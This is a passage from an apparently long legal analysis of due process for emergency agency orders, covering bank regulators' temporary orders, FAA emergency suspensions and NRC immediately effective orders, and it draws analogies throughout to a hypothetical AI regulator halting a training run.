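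A federal appeals court thought that public employers must always hold some kind of hearing before an unpaid suspension. Justice Scalia, writing for all nine justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), rejected that rule. He acknowledged that an arrest followed by a formal charge was weaker evidence than an indictment, but thought it sufficient because an independent third party had found probable cause. The private loss was also relatively small, since a short suspension costs much less than a dismissal if a prompt hearing follows. The university did not have to keep paying Homar while it investigated. (He eventually received back pay at a police officer's rate.)

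The U.S. Supreme Court returned the separate question of whether the university had then acted quickly enough to the lower court. Scalia observed that the risk of error rose substantially once prosecutors dropped the charges. At oral argument, the university's lawyers conceded that a prompt hearing would probably have been useful at that stage. So an order that was well supported when an agency issued it can need review sooner than planned. If a regulator halted a run because of one alarming test, and an outside laboratory then failed to reproduce the result, the regulator would be unwise to wait for a hearing date set weeks earlier.

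### Seized cars and interim hearings

The most recent of these decisions is less favourable to targets. In February 2019, Alabama police stopped a car that Halima Culley had lent to her son, found marijuana and a loaded gun, and seized the car. In a similar incident, police took Lena Sutton's car from a friend. Within 10 and 13 days of the seizures, Alabama began civil forfeiture cases, in which the government asks a court for permanent ownership of property connected with a crime. Both women recovered their cars as innocent owners, Culley after about 20 months. They argued that they should have had an earlier, separate hearing on whether the police could keep the cars during the forfeiture cases.

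By six votes to three, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) held that the Due Process Clause requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no preliminary hearing before it. Justice Kavanaugh relied on two earlier customs cases and on a practice of seizing goods without interim hearings that went back to 1789. To judge timeliness, courts consider four things taken from the law on speedy criminal trials:

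- how long the delay lasted
- the reason for it
- whether the owner asked for a faster hearing
- whether the delay harmed the owner's case

This test differs from the one in *Mallen* because its four factors include the owner's own conduct but not the likelihood that the original seizure was a mistake. Culley took six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to raise her defence, and Sutton never asked for an earlier hearing. A developer under a stop order should therefore demand a hearing in writing on the first day and record its losses from each week of delay.

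An agency would probably cite *Culley* to argue that it owes a developer only one timely hearing and no quicker interim review. The decision gives that argument some support, but Kavanaugh expressly confined it to preliminary hearings in civil forfeiture. He also relied heavily on history going back to the eighteenth century, and AI regulation has no comparable history. Alabama also let an owner recover a car during the case by posting a bond for twice its value, but a regulator could hardly let a dangerous run continue in exchange for a bond.

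The other opinions show that the law here is unsettled. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but thought the Mathews test was meant for public benefits such as welfare and does not control cases in which the government takes private property. He would look instead to historical practice, under which the government usually needed a jury trial before such a taking, except in areas like customs and shipping. That approach could hurt an AI regulator if a majority adopted it and extended it from forfeiture to temporary orders. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that police could hold an innocent person's car for months or years before any judge checked whether they had grounds. She stressed that many police departments keep the proceeds of forfeitures, an incentive that a safety regulator would not have if it gained no money from a halt.

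### Deadlines in other statutes

Congress can require faster review than the Constitution does, and it has done so in aviation. Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspend or revoke a certificate, such as a pilot's licence. An appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, normally puts the FAA's order on hold. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once, and the certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review that declaration. The NTSB must rule within five days, and if it finds no emergency, it puts the order on hold until it has decided the appeal.

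The table compares these deadlines with those in the surface-mining law upheld in *Hodel*, the timetable for indicted bankers and the New York law that failed in *Barchi*.

| Order | Quick interim review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | Ruling within 5 days of the request | Final decision within 60 days of the appeal |
| Surface-mine cessation order | Ruling within 5 days of the request | Written decision within 30 days |
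| Suspension of an indicted bank officer | None | Hearing within 30 days of the request; decision within 60 days after it |
| New York harness trainer's suspension, 1976 | None | No deadline for the hearing; decision within 30 days after it |

The aviation procedure partly resolves the conflict between speed and care that concerned Stevens. Within five days, the NTSB decides only whether an emergency requires the order to apply immediately. It has much longer to decide whether the holder should lose the certificate, and it does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the hearing must finish within 30 days, though a holder who needs longer to prepare can waive that limit.

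Congress added the five-day check in 2000. Before then, the FAA could keep an order in force during an appeal just by declaring an emergency, and the NTSB could take up to 60 days to decide. Under *Mallen*, that timetable might well have been constitutional in many cases, but a pilot grounded by mistake could have lost two months' work.

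## How do bank regulators' temporary orders work?

The suspension in *Mallen* barred one man from his bank. Bank regulators can also issue a temporary cease-and-desist order, which is closer to a training halt because it stops an activity. The order takes effect as soon as it is served on a bank or banker, before any hearing, but the target has ten days to ask a federal judge to block it.

Section 1818(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code gives the power to issue temporary orders to the agencies that supervise insured banks, including the FDIC, the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve. The FDIC (2024) says this power is for "the most severe situations".

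### From the charges to the order

Under the statute, reprinted in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, an agency that issues a temporary order must also serve a notice of charges, which opens an ordinary enforcement case. The notice states the facts behind an alleged violation of law, breach of a written agreement with the agency, or "unsafe or unsound practice", and sets a hearing for 30 to 60 days later. If the agency served only the notice, the bank could usually continue the conduct at issue until 30 days after the agency issued a final order following the hearing.

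To stop the conduct sooner, the agency must determine that it is likely to do at least one of the following before the case ends:

- make the bank insolvent
- significantly dissipate its assets or earnings
- weaken its condition
- otherwise prejudice the interests of its depositors

Insolvency is clearly an emergency, but almost any bad loan weakens a bank a little. The statute's phrase about timing limits the less serious grounds to urgent cases, because the agency must expect the harm to occur before the ordinary case can finish. A coal-mine inspector similarly compares the danger with the time needed to correct it. If Congress used the same phrase in an AI statute, a regulator could not halt a six-month training run over an ability that would emerge in month five if a full hearing would end in month three.

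Besides forbidding conduct, a temporary order may require a bank to sell a loan, cancel a contract, hire qualified managers or limit its growth. In some circumstances, the agency may also demand restitution. The statute sets no maximum term, so the order stays in force until the agency drops the charges or a final order takes effect, unless a court intervenes.

As a separate ground, the agency may issue a temporary order when a bank's books are so incomplete or inaccurate that the agency cannot determine the bank's financial condition through normal supervision, or cannot establish the details or purpose of a transaction that may materially affect that condition. The order may require the bank to stop the activity that caused the problem or to correct the records. The agency does not have to predict any loss, and the order ends early if the agency finds that the books are now accurate.

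An AI regulator might find this ground useful, because it will often know that a developer's safety records are missing but not whether the model is dangerous. But the bank regulator must state specific facts in its notice, and it can stop only the activity that produced the bad records. By analogy, missing test logs would justify an order to restore the logs more easily than an order to stop the whole run.

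### Ten days to sue

Within ten days of receiving a temporary order, the target may ask a federal district court to set it aside, limit it or suspend it until the agency's case ends. The target can file in the bank's home district or in Washington, D.C. Filing does not suspend the order.

If the target disobeys the order or threatens to, section 1818(d) lets the agency ask a court for an injunction, and a judge who finds disobedience has a "duty" to grant one. Anyone who ignores the injunction risks being held in contempt. The agency can also impose daily fines. The statute's figures start at $5,000 a day and rise to $1 million for the worst knowing violations, or to 1 per cent of a bank's assets if that is less.

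Under Section 1818(i), no court may "affect by injunction or otherwise" the issuance or enforcement of a notice or order, except where the banking statute provides for review. A Texas bank tested this clause in *Groos National Bank v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1978), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Clinton Manges had controlled the Groos National Bank in San Antonio since 1971. In 1973, after examiners criticised the bank's risky lending, the bank and Manges signed an agreement with the Comptroller that barred the bank from lending to him. Examiners returned in January 1976 and found that the bank had cashed a $50,000 cheque for Manges that bounced, credited another man with a $60,000 cheque from Manges that also bounced, and let Manges overdraw an account by more than $68,000. Manges covered all three amounts within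 days of the discovery, but the Comptroller considered the transactions loans that breached the agreement.

On 3 May 1976, before the Comptroller had filed any charges, the bank and Manges sued for a declaration that the agreement was invalid. Two days later the Comptroller served a notice of charges and a temporary order that stopped the bank from extending credit to Manges, several of his relatives and his business associates. The Fifth Circuit held that the district court had no power to hear the request for a declaration, because the word "otherwise" in section 1818(i) covered such requests and the bank could argue that the agreement was invalid in the agency's own proceedings.

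The judges allowed a narrow exception for a "clear departure from statutory authority". Manges had benefited from that exception in 1973, when the same court overturned the Comptroller's attempt to stop him from voting his shares because of an old criminal record. The U.S. Supreme Court later read section 1818(i) just as strictly in *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), when a bank holding company tried to block proceedings that the Federal Reserve had already begun. So if an AI statute copied the clause, a developer that expected an order could not sue to block it before it was issued.

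The bank in *Groos* also challenged the temporary order itself, but the appeals court never ruled on whether that order was justified. Before the court reached the case, the Comptroller held a hearing and issued a final order, which ended the temporary order and made the dispute about it moot. The court instead reviewed the final order and upheld it, finding that substantial evidence supported it. The temporary order had been in effect for almost nine months, from 5 May 1976 to 27 January 1977.

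Suing for damages afterwards is also difficult. When DLG Financial Corporation and Daniel De La Garza later sued the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their state and federal claims, partly because the banking statute barred them.

### Twenty-one million dollars by noon

Thomas Spiegel had been chairman and chief executive of Columbia Savings and Loan in Beverly Hills. On 5 July 1990, after a seven-month investigation, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which then regulated savings and loan associations, charged him with misusing Columbia's money. The same day it ordered him to make restitution of about $21 million by noon on 6 July. He could pay Columbia in cash, put the money in escrow, or post a bond or letter of credit.

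The examiners had found that Spiegel caused Columbia to lend $28 million to a friend without adequate collateral, and that Columbia lost $5 million on the loan. They also found that Columbia had bought four condominiums, a jet and 100 guns for his enjoyment. Shortly after he left, Columbia was insolvent by $215 million.

Spiegel sued on the day the money was due, and a district judge permanently blocked the order. The Ninth Circuit's *Spiegel v. Ryan* (1991) reversed that ruling. Spiegel had argued that the statute allowed temporary orders only to "prevent" harm, and that repaying past losses prevents nothing. The appeals judges replied that securing his assets would stop them from disappearing before Columbia could claim them, and that another subsection expressly listed restitution among the available remedies. (The statute now refers to action to "prevent or remedy" the harm, which leaves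 little of his argument.)

Spiegel's constitutional argument was more serious. Judge Norris, who wrote the opinion, assumed that the order deprived Spiegel of property but found that it met the three conditions from *Fuentes*. Protecting savings institutions and the public money behind deposit insurance was an important enough interest. The agency had to act promptly because Spiegel might have spent his assets or moved them out of reach. The statute's list of likely harms was no vaguer than the standards the Supreme Court had accepted in *Fahey* and *Mallen*.

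Norris still needed "substantial assurance" that the order was not baseless. In *Mallen*, where the phrase comes from, a grand jury had supplied that assurance, and Spiegel argued that some independent body must always do so. Norris disagreed. He found enough assurance in the statute's requirements, a decision by the head of an expert agency, and detailed findings from a long investigation, which the agency had submitted to the district court under penalty of perjury. He pointed out that nobody outside the agency had checked the seizures in the vitamin and poultry cases either.

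This helps an AI regulator, which will usually have only its own tests and staff to rely on. But the OTS had investigated for seven months before it acted. A single alarming test result from the morning of the order would be a much weaker substitute for a grand jury.

The other two judges on the panel joined the result but saw no need to decide whether an independent check was required, because Spiegel already had access to a judge. In their view, an order is "effective" at once but becomes "enforceable" only after ten days. During those ten days the target can obtain full judicial review, but if he does not ask for it, the court must enforce the order without reviewing its substance. Norris, however, would not read section 1818(d) as ruling out all review when the agency seeks enforcement.

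The statute does not clearly distinguish between effective and enforceable orders. An order takes effect on service and "shall remain effective and enforceable" while the case continues, and section 1818(d) contains no waiting period. If a regulator had to wait ten days to enforce a training halt, a developer willing to pay the daily fines could keep training, and $5,000 a day is very little compared with the cost of a large run. A statute meant to stop a run within hours would have to let a court enforce the order from the start.

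### How closely the judge looks

In *Spiegel*, the appeals court did not decide what a target can achieve in those ten days and sent the question back to the district court. The Fifth Circuit answered it more fully in *Parker v. Ryan* (1992).

Tommy Parker was a former director and officer of Mississippi Savings Bank, which the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) closed in May 1990. On 16 November the agency ordered him to post more than $13 million as security, hand over financial statements and stop disposing of his assets, except for ordinary household expenses under $5,000. He sued on the tenth day. The district judge enforced the order in March 1991 without hearing witnesses, and Parker appealed, seeking an evidentiary hearing and access to the agency's evidence.

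The Fifth Circuit held that the agency needed only a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if unrebutted, would justify the order. The agency must show, with a sworn statement of specific facts, that it followed its procedures and met the statutory grounds. In this case, the supervisor responsible for examining the bank had sworn to the facts in the agency's 35-page notice and 20-page order. A judge does not decide the case afresh, because the full hearing is still to come.

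Parker could have had a short hearing on any fact he denied under oath, but he had denied none. Judge Jones wrote that district courts "do not conduct factual hearings for fun". An AI developer that only called an order unreasonable probably wouldn't get a hearing either. It would need an engineer to swear that a test result was wrong, or that the model had no access to the tool the regulator was worried about.

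The litigation reduced Parker's security from over $13 million to $100,000 because the OTS accepted, in an assurance repeated in a court order, that he could not pay the full amount. No judge found that the original demand exceeded the agency's powers.

Randolph Lenz was less successful in *Lenz v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (2003), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He had chaired the Connecticut Bank of Commerce, which the state closed in June 2002. The FDIC accused him of arranging sham loans to borrowers who passed the money to him or his companies. It described 38 loans in 118 paragraphs of charges and ordered him to post $34 million. The order also froze his assets, except for up to $10,000 a month for living costs and legal fees.

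To freeze assets, the agency must also satisfy the federal court rule on injunctions, except that Congress excused it from showing that the loss would be immediate and irreparable. Lenz argued that the FDIC had shown no loss at all. Judge Roberts rejected this because a credit officer had sworn that eleven of the loans, with more than $20 million outstanding, were in default.

Roberts then asked whether the amount the FDIC demanded was arbitrary. The FDIC had taken its figures from a 1999 statement in which Lenz claimed over $59 million in liquid wealth. He had used that statement to win approval to buy a larger bank. It was more than three years old, but by its figures Lenz would have $25 million left after posting the security, and he had not shown that he could not live on that. Roberts refused to lower the security or raise the monthly allowance, and told Lenz to ask the FDIC for a larger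 allowance under the order's hardship clause.

Lenz had to meet the ordinary standard for an injunction to block the order in *Lenz*, including a substantial likelihood of winning and irreparable harm. The FDIC needed only the prima facie case described in *Parker* to enforce it, so a target can raise real doubts about an order and still have to obey it.

### Is a judge within ten days enough?

In *Parker*, the Fifth Circuit upheld a temporary order but called the OTS's power to issue such orders "astonishingly broad". An agency can write the charges, decide that they justify emergency action and order a person to hand over a fortune immediately. In 1978, the same court said the agency had to think the conduct was likely to "seriously" prejudice depositors. Congress had loosened the test by removing that word from the statute by the time of Spiegel's order in 1990.

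The usual defence is that early access to a judge makes up for the missing prior hearing. The two concurring judges in *Spiegel* relied on it, and the Fifth Circuit wrote in a footnote that the quick review available would defeat a due process challenge. The argument is sound as far as it goes, since Mallen's suspension survived even though he had no comparable right to go to court. But the statute sets a ten-day deadline only for filing and no deadline for the judge to rule. Parker waited more than three months for a decision on his request for an injunction, and Lenz waited three. By contrast, a coal-mine operator or a pilot gets an interim ruling within five days of asking.

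Judges sometimes block these orders. In December 2009 the FDIC issued a temporary order to stop Advanta Bank from dealing with its parent company and other affiliates, citing conflicts of interest among shared directors and inadequate records. Magistrate Judge Facciola of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the order at the bank's request in *Advanta Bank v. F.D.I.C* (2010), and on 24 February he refused to suspend his ruling. Mondaq's *Enforcement Update FDIC Loses a Round* reports that he found the FDIC had no authority to issue the order. It adds that regulators rarely use this power because it puts a heavy burden of proof on them. That is hard to reconcile with the light burden in *Parker*. One possible explanation is that Parker and Lenz had run banks that had already failed, and the agencies had detailed sworn accounts of what each man had done.

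Congress gave the regulator of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks a power very similar to the bank regulators', with the same ten-day limit for going to court (12 U.S.C. 4632). It gave another such power to the Farm Credit Administration, which supervises lenders to farmers.

### The 2026 definition of an unsafe practice

Congress has never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". Some courts use a description that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. He described it as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage.

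The FDIC and the Comptroller have adopted a narrower definition, which they proposed in October 2025 and published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September. Since 2 November, a practice has been unsafe or unsound only if it is imprudent in Horne's sense and either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely, if continued, to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

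This raises the threshold for some temporary orders. The statute still lists the same four likely harms, but the agency must first charge an unsafe practice or some other breach, and minor damage no longer makes a bank's practice unsafe, even if it is imminent. The agencies also excluded reputational harm unrelated to a bank's finances. Orders based on poor records may become harder to issue, because bookkeeping that threatens no material loss would have to break some law or agreement before the agency could bring charges.

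The new definition leaves many orders unaffected. The agencies can still act when a bank violates the law or breaks a written agreement, so the Comptroller could proceed against the Groos bank today much as he did in 1976. The definition also does not cover individuals such as Spiegel, Parker and Lenz. The 2025 proposal would have included them, but the agencies dropped that part after commenters pointed out that one officer can rarely do material harm to a large bank. Under the proposal, such an officer could have made reckless loans at a large bank without consequence, then moved to a smaller bank and made more. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, though according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) it has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

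The agencies and their critics disagreed over the word "likely". Some commenters wanted it to mean a chance of at least 51 per cent. Others preferred "reasonably foreseeable", arguing that by the time serious harm is likely it is often too late to prevent, and that a "likely" standard would force regulators to ignore improbable but very large dangers. The agencies kept "likely" and refused to attach a number to it, saying only that the risk must be more than speculative or merely possible.

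For banks this may be a reasonable compromise, because deposit insurance will repay most customers if the regulator waits too long. An AI law that also used the word "likely" would face the critics' objection. A regulator who thought a training run had a one in a hundred chance of causing mass deaths would have good reason to stop it, but could not honestly call that outcome likely.

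## How do nuclear immediately effective orders work?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors and other uses of radioactive material, can issue orders that bind as soon as they are issued and stay in force throughout any challenge. It and its predecessor have had this power since 1962. Ordinary NRC orders take effect at a later date, so the recipient can contest them first. A company or worker who receives an immediately effective order must first challenge it inside the agency, whereas a bank that receives a temporary cease-and-desist order can go straight to a federal judge.

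### From the order to the hearing

The procedure is in section 2.202 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Orders* reproduces. The power formally belongs to the agency's commissioners, but a senior official can sign the order. It may change, suspend or revoke a licence, or tell a company or an individual to stop doing something. The official must set out the alleged violations, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that justify the order, and can make it immediately effective, for stated reasons, on either of two findings:

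- public health, safety or interest requires it
- the violation, or the conduct that caused it, was wilful

The NRC does not need to show urgency to find wilfulness, which includes careless disregard of a rule. As the regulation is worded, the NRC could therefore act at once against a deliberate breach that endangered nobody. An AI regulator should be wary of copying this ground, because *Fuentes* required a special need for very prompt action to justify acting before a hearing.

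The recipient then has a short time to respond.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Sworn answer and request for a hearing | 20 days from the date of the order, unless the order sets another period |
| Motion to set aside immediate effect | With the answer or earlier |
| Staff's response to the motion | 5 days after receiving it |
| Presiding officer's ruling on the motion | "Expeditiously", which the NRC has taken to mean about 15 days |
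| Commissioners' review, if the recipient wins the motion | No deadline |
| Hearing on the order itself | "Expeditiously", but the presiding officer may delay it for good cause |

In the answer, the recipient must admit or deny each allegation. The motion is a separate, quicker challenge that asks the presiding officer, usually a panel of the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, to suspend the order until the full hearing, on the ground that it lacks adequate evidence and rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The recipient must attach sworn statements or other evidence. The presiding officer may hear live witnesses if that would help, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents for the motion.

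The presiding officer cannot stay the order while considering a motion to set aside its immediate effect. If the recipient loses, the ruling is the agency's final action on that issue, which courts normally require before they will review a decision. If the recipient wins, the ruling goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act. A company can therefore win before the agency's own judges and still have to obey the order for months.

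### An abandoned waste site in 1979

The motion is a fairly recent addition. It was not available in 1979 to the Nuclear Engineering Company, which ran a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste near Sheffield, Illinois. On 8 March the company told the NRC that it was ending its licence and all its activities at the site. An NRC director replied the next day that a licensee could not do this on its own. Inspectors visited on 9 and 16 March and found a fence in need of repair, no security, and sinkholes in the burial area, some with exposed waste. On 20 March the director ordered the company to resume its duties immediately.

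The company asked the commissioners to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the director had not alleged an immediate threat to health. Bickwit (1979), the agency's general counsel, advised them in *Nuclear Engineering Company, Inc* to decide the matter themselves. A licensing board would need time to schedule a hearing, and the order imposed safety duties that were already in force.

Bickwit attached a draft ruling, NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1979), which reviewed the director's decision for abuse of discretion. Under that test, the director had to give intelligible reasons, understand the law correctly, make suitable enquiries, and consider the relevant factors and no others. His decision would also fail if it was "demonstrably untenable" on the information he had.

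The draft upheld the order on every available ground. Water could enter the damaged trenches and carry radioactive material off the site, where nobody could recover it. A hidden danger like this could justify immediate action even if the harm lay in the future, because by then it might be impossible to correct. The company had also acted wilfully by persisting after the director's warning, and its belief that it was acting legally was no defence. On 6 June, 76 days after the company's request, the NRC refused to rescind the order's immediate effect.

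An AI regulator who feared that a developer was about to lose control of a model's weights could make the same point about irreversible harm, since nobody can recall copied weights. But the Sheffield order only required a company to guard and maintain a site it had agreed to look after. Stopping a business burdens a company more, and a court would probably want stronger evidence that the order could not wait for a hearing.

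The abuse-of-discretion test also favored the agency, because it required only that an official had reasoned sensibly. The agency did not have to prove that the facts supported the order.

### Adequate evidence and the two burdens

In July 1990 the commissioners proposed a quicker and somewhat stricter check on immediately effective orders. NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) acknowledged that the existing rules did not require the agency to hear challenges to these orders quickly. It proposed a motion to set aside an order's immediate effect and a standard of adequate evidence, both of which the commissioners adopted in 1992.

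Adequate evidence exists when the staff has reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe that the charges in the order are true and that the order is necessary to protect public health, safety or interest. The NRC modelled this on probable cause, the standard police must meet to make an arrest. The evidence must go beyond uncorroborated suspicion or accusation, but the staff does not have to show that the charges are more likely true than not. Federal courts had already accepted adequate evidence as grounds for agencies to suspend companies from bidding for government contracts, and the NRC relied on two of those decisions.

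The 1990 proposal called for a very light review of immediately effective orders. A sworn statement from a knowledgeable NRC official could be enough, even without evidence from anyone with first-hand knowledge. The presiding officer would not weigh the two sides' evidence against each other and would have to draw every inference in the staff's favour.

This standard may suit rare but very large dangers better than the bank regulators' test of whether harm is "likely". Even if the chance of mass deaths from a training run were only one in a hundred, a cautious person might well believe that a halt was necessary to protect the public. The regulator would still need trustworthy evidence for that figure. (One AI bill borrows the adequate evidence standard.)

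The NRC's regulation allows an order based on hazardous conditions alone, and the 1990 proposal anticipated orders where "no violation may be involved". But in a 2005 case about a company called Safety Light, a licensing board said the staff must have adequate evidence that the target violated a requirement, and that the violation was either wilful or posed a risk requiring immediate action. The commissioners have since repeated this test. A developer whose model unexpectedly showed a dangerous ability might not have violated any requirement, so an AI statute that borrowed the standard should make clear that a dangerous condition is enough to justify an order.

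When the recipient files a motion, it has the burden of going forward, which means it must produce some evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The staff then has the burden of persuasion and must convince the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the grounds for the order and the need for immediate effect. For example, a developer might meet its burden with an engineer's sworn statement that the regulator had tested the wrong model. The regulator would then have to show why a cautious person would still believe its result, and it would lose if it didn't persuade the judge.

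The NRC had described this division in 1990 but did not put it in the text of the regulation. The omission became apparent in the case of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In January 2006, the agency barred him from the industry for five years over false information given to the NRC. Geisen never challenged the immediate effect of his ban, but Farrar, one of the judges in his case, noticed that the regulation seemed to make the recipient prove within 20 days that the order lacked adequate evidence.

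The commissioners responded with NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), which wrote the two burdens into the regulation and confirmed that the presiding officer can order live testimony, including cross-examination. The agency called these clarifications rather than substantive changes, which is fair because licensing boards already placed the burden of persuasion on the staff.

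Two industry groups wanted much more. They asked the NRC to:

- issue immediately effective orders less often
- define adequate evidence more fully
- give recipients the investigators' report and all the evidence
- stop treating wilfulness alone as a ground
- let a ruling for the recipient take effect unless the commissioners granted the staff a stay

The commissioners declined, mainly because they thought such changes were too large for a rule meant to clarify the existing procedure. The last request deserved a better answer. An automatic stay makes sense when releasing the recipient from the order could cause a disaster, but the regulation applies it to every order, including those based only on past misconduct.

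### The ban on Joseph Shea

In October 2018 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility with seven licensed reactors, put a manager, Beth Wetzel, on paid leave, and it dismissed her the following January. Joseph Shea, then TVA's vice president for regulatory affairs, played a significant role in both decisions. Wetzel had complained about a "chilled work environment", in which employees are afraid to raise safety problems, and had told Shea that her supervisor, Erin Henderson, used company procedures to retaliate against people. NRC rules forbid a licensee to punish employees for raising such concerns.

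On 24 August 2020, the NRC's director of enforcement barred Joseph Shea from all NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. In the order, *In the Matter of Joseph Shea, Tennessee Valley Authority, Chattanooga, TN* (NRC, 2020), he found that Shea had deliberately caused TVA to break the rule against retaliation. To justify the immediate effect, he cited the significance of the issues, Shea's deliberate conduct and Shea's "very broad sphere of influence" at TVA. He wrote that without the ban, the NRC could not be reasonably sure that licensed work would be safe.

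These reasons explain why the NRC thought the case was serious, but not why it could not wait a few more weeks. Wetzel had lost her job 19 months before, and the investigation had ended in January. Shea had already given his account at a conference with NRC staff, so the agency evidently had time to hear him. However, the judges did not decide his case based on the delay, because they found a more basic problem with the evidence.

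On 22 September, Shea filed his answer and a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect. He showed that he had sent Wetzel's complaints to TVA's lawyers, who concluded that she had repeatedly made unfounded accusations against Henderson, violating company policy and federal law. A review board that included an outside auditor then agreed that TVA could dismiss her without breaking the rule against retaliation.

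On 3 November a licensing board ruled for Shea by two votes to one in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). Judges Gibson and Arnold looked closely at the charge of deliberate misconduct, which requires a person to actually know that an act will cause a licensee to break a rule. (The NRC had considered extending the charge to people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, but dropped the idea in 2015.) The staff had shown that Shea knew the rule against retaliation, but not that he knew he was breaking it, and he had been told in two internal reviews that he was not.

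The staff's lawyer called those reviews "window dressing" and said the staff would prove it at the full hearing. Gibson and Arnold took this as an admission that the staff had not yet proved it. The staff could rely on evidence not cited in the order, but it could not issue an order hoping to find enough evidence later.

Judge Froehlich dissented. He thought the majority had demanded proof of Shea's state of mind and had weighed two reports that it should have left for the full hearing. The staff had filed sworn statements from two agents and an investigation report based on interviews with more than twenty people. In his view, it was enough that Shea had intentionally dismissed Wetzel partly because of her complaints and understood, or should have understood, his duties under the law. Froehlich also worried about the effect on TVA workers if Shea could return while the case continued.

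The dissent has some force. According to the director's order, the lawyers' examples of Wetzel's "disrespectful" behaviour were her complaints about a chilled workplace and about reprisals, which is strong evidence of why she was dismissed. The majority also took the internal reviews at face value, which is hard to reconcile with the 1990 instruction to draw every inference in the staff's favour. But none of this shows that Shea knew the dismissal was unlawful after being advised otherwise. The staff had chosen a charge that depended on his knowledge, and even a low standard of evidence requires some evidence of it.

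The commissioners affirmed the ruling on 15 January 2021. NRC (2021) described the staff's burden as "not heavy" but held that the staff must have adequate evidence of each element of the violation it alleges. An AI regulator should therefore choose the grounds for an order carefully. If it accused a developer of knowingly hiding a dangerous test result, it would need evidence about what particular people knew, which it would not need if it based the order on the test result itself.

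Shea had been under the ban for 144 days when the commissioners ruled. The board had taken six weeks to decide his motion, well beyond the 15 days the agency had once expected, and the commissioners' review took another ten weeks. TVA had moved him to a job with no contact with its nuclear work. He argued that the order violated due process, but the board rejected that claim in a footnote because he could use the motion procedure. That reasoning does not address the delay. Shea waited 115 days from his motion to get a preliminary decision, whereas *Mallen* allowed the FDIC up to 90 days for a full one.

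The commissioners left the licensing board to decide whether the ban itself was justified. The case was still pending there, and NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel (ASLBP)* (2021) lists a further ruling in it on 28 January. The agency had also brought a separate case against TVA, partly over Wetzel's dismissal. NRC's *Order* (2021) records that the staff withdrew every violation and the fine in that case on 8 November 2021, five days after the licensing board decided part of it without a full hearing.

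### Three Mile Island and the public's hearing

The NRC can defend an order more easily when it rests on the physical condition of a plant. On 28 March 1979, an accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania left dangerous concentrations of radioactive gas in the building around the reactor. In July the agency suspended the authority of the operator, Metropolitan Edison, to run the unit and told it to keep the reactor shut down. The suspension was still in force the following February. Anyone could see why a damaged reactor full of radioactive gas should not restart, and the agency did not have to prove what any manager knew or intended. (The order is less useful as a guide to stopping a healthy plant, because the accident had already done most of the damage to the operator's business.)

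The gas also led to a dispute over who gets a hearing when an order takes effect at once. Workers could not clean up the building until the operator removed the gas, and the NRC's staff recommended releasing it into the air. On 12 June 1980 the NRC issued two orders without a hearing. One approved the release, and the other allowed it to proceed faster than the plant's licence permitted. These orders gave the operator permission to act, so it had no reason to object. Members of the public did object, including Steven Sholly and the group People Against Nuclear Energy.

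The challengers had little time to stop the release. On 16 June they asked the NRC to reconsider making the orders effective immediately, but it did not reply. They sued on 23 June, and three days later the court refused to block the release. The operator began venting on 28 June and finished on 11 July, staying within the NRC's radiation limits.

In November 1980, the D.C. Circuit held in *Sholly v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the NRC had broken the law. The Atomic Energy Act entitled anyone whose interest might be affected by a licence change to a hearing on request. The agency argued that it could skip the hearing because it had found that the faster release involved "no significant hazards consideration". The court ruled that this finding excused the agency only from giving 30 days' notice, and that a hearing after the venting would not have satisfied the Act. The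 Justice Department, representing the United States, agreed that the NRC should have held a hearing.

The judges decided the case although the venting was already over, because the NRC intended to keep using the same procedure and future releases could also be over before a court ruled. The objectors won only on principle. They had a legal right to a hearing before the venting, but it was of no use to them because the order had taken effect immediately.

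The ruling would also have been burdensome to follow. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the NRC approved about 400 licence amendments a year, and judges who disagreed with the ruling feared that full hearings would overwhelm the agency. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case in May 1981, but Congress changed the Act in January 1983, before the Court had decided. The change let the NRC put an amendment into effect before holding a requested hearing if it found no significant hazard. The Court then set aside the D.C. Circuit's judgment.

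Under the current version of section 2.202, outsiders adversely affected by an order can request a hearing, but only the recipient can move to set aside the order's immediate effect. In an AI case, this restriction would matter most when a regulator lifted a halt. The developer would be glad to resume at once, and people who thought the run dangerous might not get their hearing until it had finished.

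## What must the agency show a court?

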